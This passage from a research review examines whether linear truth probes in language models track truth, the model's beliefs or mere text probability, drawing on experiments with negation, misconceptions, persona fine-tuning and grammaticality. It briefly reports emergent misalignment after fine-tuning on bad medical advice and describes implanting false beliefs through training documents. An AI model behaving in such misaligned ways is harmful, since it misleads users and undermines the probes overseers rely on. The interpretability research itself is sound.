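The probes trained only on wrong answers beat the baseline by 14 to 28 percentage points, so they can't just be tracking how probable an answer's wording is. They also do nearly as well as the probes in the last column. Training a probe to pick right answers therefore doesn't require contrasting them with wrong ones.

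Yu and colleagues conclude that such directions reflect the model's answer distribution rather than the concept researchers had in mind. This is convincing if the concept is agreement with an answer key, but it doesn't follow if the concept is what the model believes, because the answer distribution may itself reflect those beliefs. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will give Sydney most of the probability when asked for the capital.

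On this reading, the conflicting pairs are questions that the model is wrong about. The positive label always goes to the answer the model takes to be false, so a probe that identified the model's beliefs perfectly would learn to score them backwards. When the model knows the answer to a new question, the probe would choose a wrong one. A belief probe would therefore reverse under conflicting training just as a mass probe would. The experiment with wrong answers can be read the same way, since a model can take one wrong answer to be more plausible than another, and a probe could learn plausibility from those pairs. This is an argument from the design of the experiments, not a finding. Testing it would require questions on which the model's answers differ from what it takes to be true.

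The results are weaker when the model writes out its working. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark 128 times each. In the conflicting training set, the right answer appeared in about 26 of the 128 solutions on average and the most common wrong answer in about 102. The probe trained on this set still picked a right solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for the probe trained on the aligned set. The 70.7% may not be impressive, since even a random choice will often be right if most of the solutions to a problem are right. But this probe apparently did not favour the rarest answers, as it would have if it had completely reversed. Perhaps the activation after a worked solution also reflects whether the working was sound.

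Yu and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-4B with a direction built from the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the direction favoured whichever answer had more mass to begin with, even when that answer was wrong. This would be odd if the direction represented correctness, but expected if it represented answer mass. It might also be expected if the direction represented belief and pushing along it made the model more confident in whatever it already took to be true.

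### Unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones when the wording becomes strange. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into Yoda's word order. For each version, they trained new probes and recorded the statements' average perplexity.

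On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 at first and fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarize the decline as a standardized slope, where a more negative number means a faster fall. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a neural network, and −0.64 for P(True), a method that asks the model whether the statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Some slopes for other models are below −1, which is impossible for a one-variable regression with both quantities in standard deviations. The scale must therefore be a different one, so the slopes are useful mainly for comparison.

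That probes get worse as the text becomes less probable does not by itself show that they track probability. AUC depends on the gap between true and false statements, and rewording can make both less probable without narrowing that gap. Suppose that "Paris is in France" has a log-probability of −9 and "Paris is in Japan" −17, and that typos lower each by 10. The true sentence's log-probability is still higher by 8, so a probe that read only probability would keep its AUC of 1. A probe that read truth could get worse, because the model may no longer identify what the garbled sentence means. The steeper fall of P(True) fits this explanation, since the model's own judgements also got worse.

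Translation lowered the AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, although some of the loss may come from mistakes by the translation software. Haller and colleagues found that how well true and false statements can be told apart depends on familiar wording. That seriously limits the use of probes on unusual text, but it doesn't mean that the probe's score measures how probable the text is.

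Haller and colleagues retrained the neural-network probe on negated sentences and found that negation did not lower its AUC. They infer that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures came from the trained probe and not from the model's representation of truth. This is probably right, but the result is weak evidence for it. True negated sentences tend to be less probable than false ones, so a probe that read probability could have learned from the retraining to classify improbable sentences as true.

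Another of their datasets, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions, so it helps test whether the probe tracks what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Before any rewording, the probe's AUC on this dataset was at least 0.75, so it could distinguish many truths from popular errors. But the probe had been trained on the same kind of question and may have learned what a popular myth sounds like. Training a probe on plain facts and testing it on misconceptions would be more informative.

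## Where the two views part, and what bears on each point

Results on negated sentences rule out the idea that truth probes only track how probable a string is, at least for probes trained on a varied mix of sentences. But a language model learns from text alone, so whatever it represents as truth might still be a more refined kind of agreement with that text.

### Truth and agreement with the training text

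*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows how a truth direction could arise from training only to predict text. Its artificial texts have four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes, as in "France Paris Churchill British". Every subject $x$ has one usual attribute, $g(x)$, and "true" means only that a subject appears with its usual attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a text are the usual ones; otherwise both are random.

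Suppose a model has memorized all the usual attributes and has to predict the last token. If it can tell from the first pair that the sequence is true, it predicts $y'$ with certainty and has no loss. If it can tell that the sequence is false, it can only spread its probability evenly over all $|A|$ attributes, for a loss of $\log|A|$. Its average loss is therefore $(1-\rho)\log|A|$. A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge. It gives the usual attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and divides the rest among the others, so that with many attributes its average loss is about

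$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{|A|} = H(\rho)+(1-\rho)\log|A|$$

where $H(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$ is the binary entropy of $\rho$. Keeping track of truth saves exactly $H(\rho)$. That is one bit when half the sequences are true, and still 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model gets its truth signal by comparing the attribute it predicted with the one it reads. In the simplest version, a network with a single layer, the first pair adds a vector $\zeta$ with four terms to the activation. If every term has a weight of 1, this vector is

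$$\zeta = \left(u_{g(x)}-u_y\right)+\left(e_{g^{-1}(y)}-e_x\right)$$

Here $e$ is the vector of a subject, $u$ is the output direction of an attribute, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ usually goes with. The term $u_{g(x)}$ is the prediction, and $u_y$ is the attribute that appeared. If $y$ is the usual attribute, both brackets are zero, so $\zeta$ has length 0. For a false pair, its length is 2. Layer normalization then rescales the whole activation to a standard length. A short $\zeta$ leaves more of that length for the next prediction, so the model is more confident after a true pair. The rescaling also makes true and false pairs linearly separable, which they weren't before.

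In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the model memorized the attributes within 1,000 training batches. The truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident after false pairs. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. Each learned only one relation, though, so this doesn't explain why one direction should work for cities, translations and sums.

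The explanation also needs falsehoods to cluster in real text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* checks this in 2,913 news articles, using 71,274 mentions of events that annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if they were independent. After one false mention, then, the chance that another is false rises from about 2% to only about 4%. By a rough calculation from these figures, one label removes only 0.2% of the uncertainty about another, whereas in the artificial texts the first pair removes practically all of it. The labels are also a loose proxy for false claims, because an article that correctly reports that a bridge did not collapse mentions an event that didn't happen without making a false claim.

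The evidence from Llama 3 8B is better. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences.

Both sides can cite this work. A sceptic can point out that the signal starts as a match between prediction and text, and that in the artificial world truth and last-token probability are the same thing, because the usual attribute is the only probable one. If the training text usually paired a subject with a popular error, the model would presumably mark the error as true. A defender of truth probes can answer that the signal is distinct from the probability of $y$, because it emerges in training long after the model has learned those probabilities, and it changes what the model predicts about an unrelated subject.

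These claims are compatible, because the defender is right about what the signal does and the sceptic is right about what it contains. They could not both be right if the artificial language included the word "not". "France not Rome" would then be true, as would hundreds of similar sequences, each individually improbable. Tracking truth would still lower the loss, but the model would have to do more than check for a match.

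### Probable falsehoods

Popular misconceptions are the obvious place to look for a difference between the two views. TruthfulQA has correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions about such misconceptions, and Haller and colleagues used it to test reworded statements.

An early comparison posted online trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B Chat, using 18 other datasets, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Among the probes that transferred well between ordinary datasets, 94.6% did well enough on TruthfulQA to count as measuring more than likelihood. This is the right design because the probes had never seen TruthfulQA's labels. But the figure is the share of probes that passed a threshold, so it doesn't show how well they did. Many did worse than prompting the model to give calibrated answers. Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. For example,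 the answer to a question about which countries work longer hours than Mexico can change from year to year.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a much larger gap between probes and measures based on the model's output. These are AUCs on TruthfulQA:

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
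| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. The table doesn't directly compare truth with text probability, because token entropy, semantic entropy and P(True) all differ from the log-probability of the answer. Semantic entropy is also usually computed as one value per question, so it could hardly separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

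A bigger problem is that the supervised probes were trained on TruthfulQA's own labels, as Haller and colleagues' probes were. Cho and colleagues kept the training and test questions separate, but a probe could still learn what a myth sounds like. Some results suggest that this happened. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is unlikely to have stored most of the answers, yet its probe reached 0.80. On three ordinary question sets, that model's TruthfulQA probe had an average AUC of 0.50, and across eight models the averages ran from 0.39 to 0.66. What the probes learned from the misconceptions was therefore of little use for ordinary facts. The probes still worked on paraphrased answers, with an AUC of 0.93, but a probe that had learned to recognize myths could recognize paraphrased ones too.

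The CCS results are harder to explain away, since CCS trains without labels and still reached 0.80 and 0.85 on the two larger models. However, CCS can pick up any property that splits the pairs consistently, and sounding like a myth could be one. Training on several datasets together raised the AUC on an unseen ordinary dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. This is good evidence that the datasets share a direction, but not that the direction tracks anything different from the model's answers. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) did about as well as the probes on the same ordinary datasets.

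Role-play is another way to test this, because it can make a model assert falsehoods without teaching it that they are true. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. When asked who they were, the trained models identified as the persona in 98.4% of replies. The probe's scores were scaled so that simple false statements averaged 0 and simple true ones averaged 1. Some beliefs from the persona's time are now known to be false, such as that the aether transmits light waves. Fine-tuning raised the score of these beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were accepted then and are still true scored 0.86. If the probe tracked what the model was inclined to say, the score of the false beliefs should have risen much more.

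The outdated beliefs had therefore started at about 0.38. Before persona training, they scored almost the same at every layer as false statements on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected, so the beliefs' frequency in old books probably doesn't explain their high starting score. A separate probe could tell the two groups apart with 95% accuracy, so the activations do distinguish them, but that probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The truth probe thus seems to ignore whether anyone ever held the belief. Both groups did start well above simple falsehoods such as wrong cities, as one would expect if plausibility affects the score.

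Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood. They measured how fully the model adopted the persona but not the log-probability of the statements, so the claim that the outdated beliefs became more probable as text is an assumption. It is also uncertain whether those beliefs were more probable than the other falsehoods to begin with, because modern writing mentions the aether mostly to dismiss it.

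The same study also includes a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on unrelated topics. The model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, but its truth scores for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators rose by 0.28. By contrast, the persona models stayed in character nearly all the time, and their scores hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the statements differ, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the probe measures how likely the model is to say something.

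Slocum and colleagues found that implanting a falsehood, by training on documents that assert it, moves the truth score much further. The failures, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, are more informative than the successes, because in the successes training also made the claims more probable. The false law of gravity had as many training documents as subtler errors. After training, the model used the law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. If only the new documents mattered, the false law should have been as easy to implant as an obscure falsehood about Roman concrete. A sceptic can reply that the original training text contains far more about gravity, so 40,000 documents make less difference. We can't choose between these explanations without the log-probabilities of the claims before and after training.

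*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) avoids the problem of labels by using the Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens translates activations in the middle of a model into words, and the paper measures how strongly words like "false" and "incorrect" come up. In a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on one false fact, these words still came up for other false facts, but not for the one in its training documents. They also came up in the original model when its prompt stated a false fact, although stating a claim presumably makes its repetition more probable.

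They then fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each introduced by a special tag that stated the fact. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the words for falsity almost disappeared. Training frequency can't explain this, since the model had never trained on documents about that fact. Probability in context could still explain it, because the model had learned that the text after the tag agrees with the tag.

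### Separating the two by design

Few of these experiments measure or control the probability of the statements themselves. Linguists have dealt more directly with the same confound, which arises for them because grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to separate ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than log-probability did on three English benchmarks of grammaticality, but it was worse than log-probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. The rank correlation between its scores and log-probability was only 0.09 to 0.47. The probe could have used probability, since a linear model could predict a sentence's average log-probability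 from its last activation with an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.68. But the damaged sentences were presumably much less probable than the originals, so training did not penalize the probe for using probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained mass-mean probes on data that discouraged them from relying on probability. The grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth of their data and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, so a probe that learned probability would have treated less probable sentences as grammatical. They then tested the probes on a dataset not used for this training. Across 25 models, the largest average drop in accuracy compared with ordinary training was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. However, these probes are not very accurate. In another experiment, the five strongest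 models averaged about 67% in English, and at that level a three-point drop would be nearly a fifth of the margin over guessing. Even so, the probes' judgments clearly did not reverse.

The design would also work for truth, with one complication. Li and Kim selected sentences by their total probability, which depends heavily on length and rare words. An ungrammatical or false sentence can be probable overall and still contain a surprising word where the error occurs. For example, "Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso" probably has a lower total probability than "Paris is in Italy", but its ending is far more predictable. A truth probe trained on such pairs could succeed by detecting how predictable the ending is.

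A proper reversed set for truth would therefore need true statements with improbable endings and false statements with probable ones. Negated sentences can supply many of both, such as "Paris is not in Japan" and "Paris is not in France", but half of the set should be affirmative so that the probe can't rely on "not". For the affirmative half, one could look for errors that a model tends to make when completing a sentence but not when asked the question directly. For example, a model might complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" but answer "Canberra" when asked. Without checking the model's direct answers, the set would contain many false statements that the model believes, and the results of a probe for the model's beliefs would reverse too.

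After training on this set, the probe should be tested on ordinary affirmative statements about new topics. Its AUC should fall below 0.5 if it tracks the probability of the ending and stay high if it tracks truth. A probe that tracks answer mass would also keep a high AUC, because the selection guarantees that the model gives the right answer when asked. Distinguishing it from a truth probe would require prompts that change the model's answers, like the scoring rule in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that rewards wrong answers.

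There is also a cheaper test that needs no new statements. Li and Kim removed from their grammaticality direction $\theta$ whatever it shared with a direction $\phi$ for another property, such as plausibility:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta\cdot\phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

Accuracy hardly changed. When $\phi$ was instead the average of grammaticality directions from other datasets, the probe could no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so the method does remove what it is meant to. The same test could be run for truth, with $\theta$ as the direction from plain city statements and $\phi$ as the direction from the likely dataset. On the 70B model, the probe trained on plain city statements misclassified most negated city statements. If the part that $\theta$ and $\phi$ share is text probability, removing it should raise accuracy on the negated statements above 50%.
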